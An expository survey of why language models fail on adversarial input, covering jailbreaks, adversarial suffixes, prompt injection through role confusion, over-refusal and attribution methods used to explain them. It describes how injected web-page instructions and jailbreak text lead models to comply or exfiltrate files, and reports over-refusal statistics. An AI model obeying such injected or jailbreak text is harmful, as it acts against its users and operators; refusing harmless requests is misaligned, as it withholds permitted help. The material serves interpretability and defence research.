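# Token-level and structural explanations of why language models fail under adversarial input

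## The failures to be explained and the kinds of explanation offered

Language models trained to be safe and useful still fail on some inputs, often ones that differ only slightly from inputs they handle well. A model may answer a request it would otherwise refuse, follow a command hidden in a web page, refuse a harmless question, or get a trivial sum wrong because of an irrelevant sentence next to it. Some researchers attribute these failures to particular words or symbols, others to the prompt's layout or its meaning. Methods for identifying the cause range from scoring each word to altering the model's internal state while it runs.

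### What a chat model reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for every token that could come next, and builds its reply one token at a time. A conversation must also reach the model as a single sequence, so the software around the model wraps each message in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the message begins and ends. Some of these tokens are role tags, which label text as coming from the system (the standing instructions of whoever runs the service), the user, a tool such as a web browser, or the model itself.

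The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each piece of text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that a model should treat text under a user tag as external, possibly hostile and needing a response, and should use text under a tool tag but never obey it. OpenAI's documentation for its "harmony" message format ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and the higher role prevails when instructions conflict. But a tag is only a few tokens in the sequence, and the ranking holds only as far as training has made the model's behaviour depend on it.

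The template inserts a few more tokens, called post-instruction tokens, between the user's request and the reply. They are identical for every prompt and add nothing to the request, but the model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, after processing everything before it.

After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to decline harmful requests and help with the rest. Models trained this way tend to decline in stock phrases ("Sorry, I cannot"). In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) follow the common practice of counting refusals by searching replies for such phrases. The count is crude because it includes replies that open with an apology and then help anyway.

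### Four failures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks are readable and rely on role-play, persuasion or translation into a less common language. An adversarial suffix is a usually unreadable string that attackers append to a request. They find it by automated search for strings that make an affirmative opening such as "Sure" more likely. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines this kind of attack. The usual measure of a jailbreak or suffix is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

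Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, a failure called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an everyday programming question that shares most of its words with an alarming one. The standard test for over-refusal is XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts hand-written by Röttger and colleagues. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), they identified "lexical overfitting" as a main cause, meaning that models had learned to refuse when they saw certain words, largely regardless of what the sentence asked for.

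There is some evidence that over-refusal and harmful compliance do not simply result from setting a single refusal threshold too low or too high. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on harmless and toxic prompts and found almost no correlation between the two failure rates (r = −0.032). Some models did fit the single-threshold explanation. On the benchmark OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while the figures for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. But Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of the toxic ones, and Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Twenty-one models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the two language models that graded the replies differed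 considerably in what they counted as harmful compliance. Still, a single threshold can't easily explain a model that does badly on both measures, so reversing an explanation of why jailbreaks work will probably not explain over-refusal.

In prompt injection, a model obeys an instruction from the wrong source. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the page contains an instruction to send a private file to some address, and the assistant sends it. The instruction need not look harmful, and obeying it might have been right if the user had typed it, so an explanation has to cover the source of the text as well as its wording. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to role confusion, in which the model represents text as coming from whichever role it resembles, even when its tag marks a different role.

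Other failures are plain mistakes. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy fell sharply. Later models still have this problem to some extent. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. When the distractors were probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but right only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length.

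The best-known example of this kind is weaker than its reputation. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a remark about how much cats sleep to a maths problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the paper's own results table, however, the cat remark left DeepSeek R1's error rate unchanged (1.0 times the baseline) and raised that of a smaller model distilled from R1 by about a quarter. The headline rise for R1, from 1.5% to 4.5%, counts an error if any of three added sentences caused one. The most effective of the three on R1 was a question suggesting a wrong number, which is a false hint rather than an irrelevant remark. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a larger scale, and its results suggest that irrelevant text does the most damage when it looks relevant. Across eleven datasets,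 random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 70.8, and passages written to resemble the question lowered it to 48.0.

### Token, arrangement, meaning

Suppose a gardening teacher types "Step 1: find the weed. Step 2: kill it at the root. Write step 3." and the model refuses. Any of the following could explain the refusal.

A token-level explanation attributes the failure to a particular token, in this case "kill". If that is right, replacing "kill" with "pull" and changing nothing else should get the teacher an answer. Lexical overfitting is an explanation of this type.

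A structural explanation attributes the failure to how the input is arranged. For example, a model might refuse a request because it is written as numbered steps with the last one left open, a layout the model may have seen in training mostly with requests it should refuse. If this explanation is right, the model should answer the request when it is written as an ordinary sentence with nearly the same words. Arrangement includes order, position, formatting and the template, which determines the role tag a passage appears under and what comes between the passage and the reply.

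One explanation for why a model refuses a request about killing weeds is that it represented the request as one for instructions on hurting something, or perhaps as one about drugs, given the other sense of "weed". If so, the model should also refuse a rewording that drops both words but leaves the misreading in place, and it should not refuse a request that uses "kill" in a plainly different sense.

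Simple tests often fail to distinguish these explanations. Replacing "kill" with "pull" changes both a token and the meaning of the sentence, so if the model then answers, the result fits the first and third explanations equally well. The causes may also interact. If "kill" leads to refusal only when it follows "Step 2:", the refusal can't be divided into a share due to the word and a share due to the layout. Any method that scores tokens separately has to assume that such interactions are uncommon.

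Real cases are just as ambiguous. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a message that Llama-3-8B refused, in which the writer says "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish." They conclude that words for a demographic group can trigger refusal on their own. They may well be right, but the message also opens as if the writer is about to say something rude ("Imma be real for a second"), and we can't tell from a single refusal whether the tone or the demographic word triggered it.

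### Compared with what?

The question "Why did the model refuse?" is incomplete because it doesn't say what the model might have done instead. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". A standard method for scoring how much each input word mattered to "barking" tends to rank "from", the word just before it, highest, but "from" explains little more than why a verb in "-ing" follows. The word "dog" explains why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying", while "stop" explains why it chose "barking" instead of "walking", since people mostly stop dogs from doing things that people dislike. Yin and Neubig call the actual output the target and the alternative the foil. They take this idea from the philosophy of explanation, as does *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal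 Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), which applies it to classifiers and multiple-choice questions.

The natural foil for a jailbreak is a refusal. Without this contrast, an explanation may account for the reply being in English or on the right topic, but not for the failure. A second kind of contrast is between inputs, to explain why the model complied with one prompt but refused another. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) make this comparison in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, pairing each successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model had refused.

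An explanation can have a proper contrast and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human and faithful if it matches how the model arrived at its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlights wouldn't show how the model reached its output. Neither human approval nor usefulness can therefore be the test of faithfulness. They also think complete faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation simplifies what it explains, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

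In the gardening case, "kill" is a very plausible cause of the failure, which is a reason for some caution. When the input contains an unreadable suffix, no token in the suffix looks like the cause to a human, so plausibility offers little guidance and an explanation has to be based on tests of the model.

### Looking inside

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, a few dozen of them in the models that researchers usually take apart. The numbers at a given token position after a given layer are that position's activations. Zhao and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

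h_t^l = h_t^(l−1) + Attn^l(x_t) + MLP^l(x_t)

where h_t^l stands for the activations at position t after layer l. Each layer adds two things to what was already there. The MLP term is a calculation on that position alone. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, each with its own weight, and it is the only route by which one position can affect another. Information never flows backwards, so the activations at "weed" cannot reflect "kill" later in the prompt, whereas those at the post-instruction tokens can reflect the entire request.

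Many properties seem to correspond, roughly, to directions in the space of activations. Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness by subtracting the average activation over harmless instructions from the average over harmful ones. Changing the strength of a refusal direction raises or lowers the chance that the model refuses. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, but it can easily learn a different property instead. In ordinary conversations, text under a user tag also reads like something a user would write, so a probe for the tag might detect the style. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues trained their probes on identical passages wrapped in each of five role tags in turn. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They learn to reconstruct each activation from a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. Each feature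 should match a concept that a human can name, but the name is an interpretation that people add afterwards.

Reading a model's activations yields only correlations. Lee and colleagues observed that models attend more to distracting tokens when they answer wrongly, but the attention might cause the error or merely accompany it. Researchers have to intervene on the input or the model to find out which. Ablation removes or blanks a part of either one. Steering adds a direction to the activations. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, for example by inserting activations from a refused request into the run of a successful jailbreak. Attention knockout stops attention from carrying information from one group of tokens to another.

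Zhao and colleagues used steering to separate harmfulness from refusal, which earlier work had tended to merge. They took harmless instructions, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should answer no. Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. This is much better evidence for a representation of meaning than a probe could give, but interventions also have weaknesses. Kumar and Ahuja point out that steering too strongly takes the activations outside their normal range and produces nonsense. And a change that restores refusal shows that the altered part can control refusal, but not quite that the jailbreak worked through that part.

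Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A general explanation might be that jailbreaks succeed by weakening the model's representation of harm, while a local one concerns a single prompt. Kumar and Ahuja argue for local explanations because different jailbreaks may strengthen or suppress different concepts, and a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for cyberattacks. If they are right, a general explanation could be true on average but wrong about a particular prompt.

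Steering, patching and knockout require access to a model's parameters, so most of the internal evidence comes from open-weight models. Ben-Tov and colleagues used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion, and Kumar and Ahuja used models of up to 27 billion. These models are much smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026, and nobody has shown that explanations found in them also hold for those systems. Experiments that need only a model's replies can be run on larger commercial systems. Gema and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, and Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but newer models have since surpassed both.

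## How token scores are computed

A token-scoring method takes a prompt x and a number f(x) that measures something about the model's output, and gives each token in the prompt an attribution score. For a refusal, f could be the log-odds of refusing rather than answering, log(p(refuse)/p(answer)), where answering is the foil, the alternative to which refusal is compared. This is zero when the two are equally likely and grows as refusal becomes more likely relative to answering.

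Besides choosing a scoring formula, a researcher has to decide which output f measures and what the model receives in place of an absent token. Either decision can change the scores as much as the formula does, though papers tend to present the formula as the whole method.

### Deleting tokens and adding them back

Leave-one-out deletion is the simplest formula. The score of token i is

d_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

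and it measures how much the prompt, as written, depends on that token. A prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 runs of the model, and the researcher needs no access to the model's parameters.

Deleting one token at a time gives misleading scores when several tokens have the same effect. Suppose a gardener asks "Which poison will kill this weed?" and the model refuses whenever a prompt contains "poison" or "kill". Let f be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. If we delete "poison", f stays at 1 because of "kill", so "poison" scores 0. Likewise, "kill" scores 0, even though the model would answer if we deleted both words. Deletion could also miss a jailbreak instruction that is stated in three different ways.

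Now suppose the model refuses only when the prompt contains both words. Deleting either one ends the refusal, so each word scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although there is only one refusal to explain.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid both results by averaging. Start with every token absent and add the tokens back in some order, crediting each with the change in f when it joins. The Shapley value is a token's average credit over all possible orders:

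φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_ω [f(S_i(ω) ∪ {i}) − f(S_i(ω))]

Here ω runs over the n! orders, S_i(ω) is the set of tokens already present when i is added, and f(S) is the value of f when the prompt contains only the tokens in S. If either word is enough for a refusal, whichever is added first raises f from 0 to 1 and the other leaves it unchanged. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. If the model refuses only when both words are present, the later one raises f from 0 to 1, and each again scores 1/2. The scores always add up to the change in f between the empty prompt and the full one. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule combines this property with three further properties of a fair division.

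The Shapley values are the same for both rules, so the gardener can't tell from them which one the model follows. For this reason, *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) also reports each token's deletion score and the effect of adding the token alone to the empty prompt. This effect is 1 for each word if either is enough and 0 if the model needs both.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires computing f for all 2^n subsets of the tokens, which is over a million for a 20-token prompt, so researchers usually draw a random sample of token orders. Mohammadi split a prompt into 49 pieces and sampled 1,000 orders, which takes up to 50,000 runs of the model, compared with 50 for deletion. Sampling also adds error, though the standard errors here were small, at 0.02 to 0.05 log-odds for the pieces Mohammadi tabulates.

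*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact Shapley values efficiently by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. For every token in a supporting document, the method stores a numerical summary of the preceding text. To explain a token in the model's reply, it finds the stored entries whose preceding text is most similar to the reply token's and has them vote on the next token. An algorithm can compute Shapley values for this vote in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens. The scores are exact, but they describe the vote rather than the language model. The formula also gives a document token a positive score only if it is identical to the reply token. This is reasonable for tracing a name or a date to its source, the method's intended use, but it means that "kill" could never get a positive score for the "Sorry" at the start of a reply.

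### Gradients

A researcher who has the model's parameters can use calculus instead of deletion. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers e_i, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient ∂f/∂e_i for every token at once. The size of the gradient, which many papers call saliency, measures how sensitive f is to a tiny change in that token's embedding. A common variant is gradient times input,

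e_i · ∂f/∂e_i

which estimates how much f would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Either score takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero, but often it doesn't. Let a and b be the strengths of "poison" and "kill" in the gardener's prompt, from 0 for absent to 1 for present, and let f = min(1, a + b), a gradual version of the rule that either word is enough. In the actual prompt, a and b are both 1, so their sum is 2 and f is at its maximum of 1. Slightly reducing either strength doesn't change f. The function is saturated, so its gradient is 0, and gradient times input is also 0.

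Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input e′ to the actual input e:

IG_i = (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂e_i dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both strengths equal α and f = min(1, 2α). The slope for each word is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each word scores 1/2. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over K points, which takes K forward and backward passes. Most of those points are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any text, so the scores partly reflect how the model behaves on inputs that no user could enter.

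The same calculation for the rule that needs both words, with f = max(0, a + b − 1), completes the comparison:

| Score for each word | Either word is enough | The model needs both words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the word alone | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Attention weights

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them in any case. Each layer contains a number of attention heads, and in each head position t gives every position j up to and including its own a weight

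w_tj = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_t · k_m / √d)

where q_t and k_j are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the activations at the two positions, and m runs over the same positions as j. The weight is the share of position j in what the head reads at position t.

This formula doesn't include f, so the weights are the same whether we want to explain why the model refused, replied in English or began with a capital letter. A head may also give a token a large weight but pass on information that later layers ignore. In the gardener's case, "kill" could have almost any weight under either rule, so the table has no row for attention. Because the weights in a head always add up to 1, a long suffix can also reduce the weight on the request simply by being long.

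### Which output to explain

The first token of the reply is the most convenient output to use, because one run of the model gives its exact probabilities. It works for refusals that open with a stock phrase, but not for replies that apologise and then help. Providers of closed models often hide most of these probabilities, and Mohammadi suggests estimating them from repeated samples of the reply, which multiplies the number of runs needed.

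A token's score also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. Mohammadi studies models that stand in for human respondents in market research, and one of the test questions offers a choice between two flights. When Mohammadi inserted blank lines after the question, the probability that Gemma 4 31B would choose the cheaper flight never rose above one in a thousand, so the blank lines had almost no effect on that scale. But the log-odds varied over a range of 5.19. A probability close to zero can hardly move even when the model's preference changes a great deal, and the same problem arises when a model refuses with near certainty.

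Scoring tokens by their effect on the whole reply requires a way to compare replies. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) removes subsets of the prompt's tokens, has the model write a new reply each time, and measures how similar each new reply is to the reply to the full prompt. It measures similarity with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives less weight to common words. A token gets a high score if the replies are more similar to the original when the token is present. The scores therefore show which tokens keep the reply's wording the same, and these can be quite different from the tokens that made the model comply. For example, a successful jailbreak might also ask for an answer in French. If the model complies in English once "French" is deleted, the two replies will share hardly any words, and "French" may well get the highest score even though the model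 complied without it.

Despite its name, the method also doesn't compute exact Shapley values. Horovicz and Goldshmidt score a token by subtracting the average similarity without it from the average with it, which differs from the averaging in Shapley's formula. If any one of three words were enough to cause a refusal, the plain difference over all subsets would give each word 1/4, while Shapley's formula would give each 1/3. At the lowest sampling setting, the method uses only prompts with a single token missing, so it misses whatever deletion misses. Horovicz and Goldshmidt report higher accuracy when they sampled at least 40% of all subsets than at lower settings, but doing this for a 20-token prompt would require generating more than 400,000 replies.

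The main test of TokenSHAP was to insert random words into ordinary prompts and check that these words scored low. The average gap in score between original and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model asked to rate the words, and 0.017 for scores assigned at random. About half of TokenSHAP's gap therefore appears even with random scores. The test also assumes that random words don't affect the model, which is doubtful in research on adversarial suffixes.

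In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) present a detector that places a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt and flags the prompt as a jailbreak if the model has low confidence in its first reply token. To find out why this works, they computed saliency separately for each of the first ten reply tokens on Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chat model, and measured the share that fell on the added instruction. The share was larger for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks, and the difference was clearest at the first reply token and shrank when they averaged over the first five or ten. They concluded that jailbreak text draws the model's focus away from the instruction.

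Prompt length could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues multiply the instruction's share of total saliency by √((m + q)/m), where m is the number of tokens in the instruction and q is the number in the user's prompt. This corrects for only part of the effect of length. If every token had the same saliency, a six-token instruction would score 0.5 before an 18-token question and 0.1 before a 594-token jailbreak. A fair comparison requires jailbreaks and harmless prompts of similar length.

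The detection results are better evidence that the instruction affects the two kinds of prompt differently. When harmless prompts were paired with jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces readable text, Vicuna 7B had higher confidence on the harmless prompt in 16% of pairs without the instruction and 79% with it. This comparison only adds the instruction and measures the model's confidence, so it doesn't depend on how one divides up the saliency.

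### When the output belongs to another model

Some researchers use a second language model to judge how harmful a reply is, then explain the judge's score. In *JailNewsBench*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instructed nine models to turn real news articles into fake ones, with and without added jailbreak text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 graded the results for harmfulness. Integrated Gradients was then used to split the credit for the grade among the original instruction, the jailbreak text and the news article, based on the five highest-scoring tokens in each. Under attack, the jailbreak text received 0.22 to 0.31 of the credit for the three commercial models and 0.37 to 0.48 for the six open-weight ones. For GPT-5, the instruction received 0.43, the jailbreak text 0.27 and the article 0.30. Kaneko and colleagues infer that jailbreak text mainly gets the attack past a refusal, while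 the original instruction does more for the quality of the fake article.

However, the gradients are computed through the judge, so at best the split explains what influenced the judge. The function in their formula takes the prompt and the finished reply and returns the grade. The attacked model contributes only the reply, which is already fixed. A phrase that was decisive in getting the model to comply might have no effect on the grade, and any other model that wrote the same reply would receive the same scores.

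It is unclear how Kaneko and colleagues computed the token scores. The grading prompts they print contain the real article and the fake one, and in one case the headline, but neither the instruction nor the jailbreak text. Integrated Gradients also requires access to a model's parameters, which the companies behind the three judges don't provide, and the description of the attribution method doesn't name a substitute.

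For the benchmark, Kaneko and colleagues also ran the instructions without the jailbreak text, which tests its effect directly. Adding the text raised the attack success rate by 24 to 29 percentage points in the commercial models (from 51.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5) and by 16 to 20 points in the open-weight ones. So the text made more difference in the models where it received less of the attribution. The open-weight models complied more often without the text, which left less room for an increase, but converting the rates to log-odds narrows the gap without reversing it. These success rates are much more useful than the attribution for finding out what the jailbreak text did to the attacked models.

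### What stands in for an absent token

Choosing a baseline, like choosing a foil, determines what the input is compared with. In the main version of Mohammadi's flight question, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, flight B costs $350 and takes two, and the model must answer with a single letter. In a later revision of the paper, Mohammadi tested four open-weight models from 2026, replacing absent words with underscores and computing Shapley values for the log-odds of "A". In Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit, counting positive and negative scores alike. The highest-scoring piece was the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with one letter. Across questions about flights, hotels and smartphones, the median share of credit for the products' attributes was at most 40.1% in every model.

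The models do take the prices into account. When one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, every model chose it with a probability above 0.9. Removing any one price or travel time from the full prompt moved Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, whereas the Shapley values of the same four items were between 0.03 and 0.37 in absolute value. The Shapley values are smaller because they average over many prompts that consist largely of underscores, where a lone "$200" gives the model very little information.

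Mohammadi checked whether the type of filler mattered. For Qwen 3.8 27B on flight questions, the prices and times received a median 19.1% of the credit. This share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% when Mohammadi replaced the underscores with empty strings or random tokens, or used probabilities instead of log-odds. Dividing the prompt differently had a much larger effect. The share rose to 64.7% when everything except the four values was treated as a single piece. Anyone who claims that most of the credit goes to the presentation therefore needs to state how many pieces it was divided into.

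A second experiment avoids underscores by editing the intact question. It scores ten small changes of wording or layout, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option", and a $150 change in one price. These eleven changes have only 2,048 combinations, so the Shapley values are exact, and every combination is a question that a researcher might have asked. In Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer, the ten wording and layout changes together outweighed the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. In the two Gemma models, the price change outweighed them on three quarters of the questions. This is better evidence than the 11.2% that presentation matters, because none of it comes from garbled prompts.

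Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the cheaper price in 1,024 rewordings of the question. This raised the probability that Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight in 347 rewordings, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. The Shapley value of "only" was 0.03, about the same as for a word with no influence.

Placing the sentence "You are a consumer" before the question cut Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, yet the sentence received about 1% of the credit in the token scores. Mohammadi's explanation is that the sentence changed how the model responded to the flights, so most of its influence appeared in the scores of other words. Many jailbreaks also begin by giving the model a role, and token scores could miss the effect of that role in the same way.

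## Theorems and tests that bear on token scores

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients gave each word a score of 1/2 under both of the gardener's rules, so the scores didn't reveal which rule the model followed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a similar ambiguity affects a large class of methods. Other researchers have tested whether token scores predict the effect of editing the input, and some have found ways to make the scores deliberately misleading.

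### What a complete score leaves open

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

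A single input feature is enough to show the problem. Take the two models

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 3 − 4 = −1, because g has already peaked at x = 3/4. Raising the input slightly raises f and lowers g. A score of zero is no safer to interpret. The function x − x² equals 0 at both ends, so x scores 0, yet the slope at x = 1 is −1.

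For the general theorem, choose any two ways in which the output might respond when one feature moves within a small window around its actual value, such as rising and falling. A tester sees only the scores and has to decide which of the two the model does. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the tester's success rate on models that respond in the first way, sensitivity is the success rate on models that respond in the second, and both refer to the model on which the tester does worst. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 1/2 for each, which already reaches the limit. The proof works by bending the model outside the window. Whatever the model does inside, there is some way to continue it outside that produces any score we like, so models with opposite behaviour near the input can share a score.

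This construction needs a baseline outside the window and a class of models flexible enough to include the bent ones. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, whereas for linear models the scores recover the behaviour exactly. Judging the tester on the worst model is more debatable, since training might rarely produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to expect trouble anyway. In a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also tested small networks, though not language models, trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on nearly all of the tasks. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

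The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, so applying it to tokens takes some care. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A position in a prompt can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, so the theorem probably does extend to questions such as the effect of replacing "kill" with "pull". It is less informative about whether a token is present or absent. In a one-word prompt, the Shapley value is exactly the effect of deleting the word. The problem with "poison" and "kill" arises because the Shapley formula averages over prompts in which the other word is missing.

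Plain gradients and deletion scores aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes, but swapping one word for another is not a small change. They advise defining the question, then running the model on the inputs needed to answer it. This always works in principle, though the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell, more than 90% of the time, whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. Testing a single substitution, such as whether the gardener would get an answer with "pull", takes only one more run.

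### Rankings across retrained models

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in that model. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to the sense of "complete" that concerns scores adding up.

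Suppose "poison" and "kill" nearly always occur together in the training data, and two training runs with different random seeds produce one model that relies more on "poison" and another that relies more on "kill". A ranking faithful to both models would have to put each word above the other, and leaving the pair unranked would make the ranking incomplete. That is essentially the whole proof, and it depends on the premise that training can produce two such models. Caraker and colleagues argue that such models are inevitable when training is random and treats the correlated features alike, though they concede that one step of the argument is informal. They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, but this check can't establish that the premises hold for real models.

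The paper's title page lists three independent researchers and no journal or conference, so the work is best treated as an unreviewed preprint. The paper also misdescribes the earlier theorem, claiming that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity are incompatible, when Integrated Gradients has both. The mistake doesn't affect the short proof, but it is a reason to check the empirical claims, such as the finding that 68% of 77 public datasets gave unstable rankings.

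The result doesn't apply to token scores in one fixed model, because there is no second model whose ranking could conflict with the first. Caraker and colleagues list this among the exceptions. Their importance scores also describe a feature's role in the model as a whole, whereas a jailbreak researcher usually wants to explain a single prompt. The result would matter for a broader claim, such as that safety training in general makes models refuse because of "kill" rather than "poison". Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over some 25 separately trained models and reporting ties, which is hardly practical for large language models.

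### Prompts the model never met

A model might refuse to answer "Which poison will kill this weed?" Deleting "kill" leaves "Which poison will this weed?", and the model might respond by asking what the user means. Because the model no longer refuses, "kill" gets a high deletion score, but perhaps any deletion that made the sentence ungrammatical would have had the same effect. This is the out-of-distribution problem. A prompt with missing tokens is unlike the model's training text, so a change in the output may reflect the oddness of the remaining text as well as the loss of information.

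The problem also affects tests of the scores. A common way to test a ranking of tokens is to remove the highest-ranked ones first and see how soon the output changes. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) examined this test on BERT and RoBERTa, two older transformers trained here to classify texts. They ranked the tokens by Integrated Gradients, replaced them one at a time with an unknown-word marker, and counted the replacements needed to change the predicted class.

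One of their examples is an extract from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", which the classifier rated positive with 99.1% confidence. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" reduced this to 71.7%. Also masking "The" and "and" raised it to 94.8%, although only "words" remained. The ranking seems to have put the most important words first, but the predicted class never changed, so it would get the worst possible score on the test. Most of the later change in confidence must come from how this classifier happens to treat strings of unknown words.

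Two models can be equally good at a task but differ greatly in how often masking changes their predictions. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7), but masking never changed the predicted class in 9% of samples for BERT and 86% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had taken low scores on such tests as a sign that RoBERTa is less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues disagree, and the dataset supports them. About 91% of the comments are not toxic, and removing words from a non-toxic comment seldom makes it toxic, so a model that still classifies what remains as non-toxic is probably correct.

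They also found that the models' internal representations of masked texts moved further from the average of the original dataset as the number of masks grew. This fits the off-distribution explanation, though it doesn't prove that the shift caused the erratic predictions. They conclude that masking tests are unsuitable for comparing models but still meaningful for comparing explanations of the same model. The second claim may be too strong, because two methods can pick different words in the same text, and masking one set may leave a more unusual sentence than masking the other.

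### Testing with fluent replacements

A possible solution is to replace the important tokens with other words that keep the text natural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tried this in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They scored the tokens in a text with a contrastive version of each attribution method, using the model's second choice of label as the foil. They then masked the top 10% of tokens and had a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps with words meant to produce the foil label. If the prediction didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. A method does well if the editor has to change few tokens.

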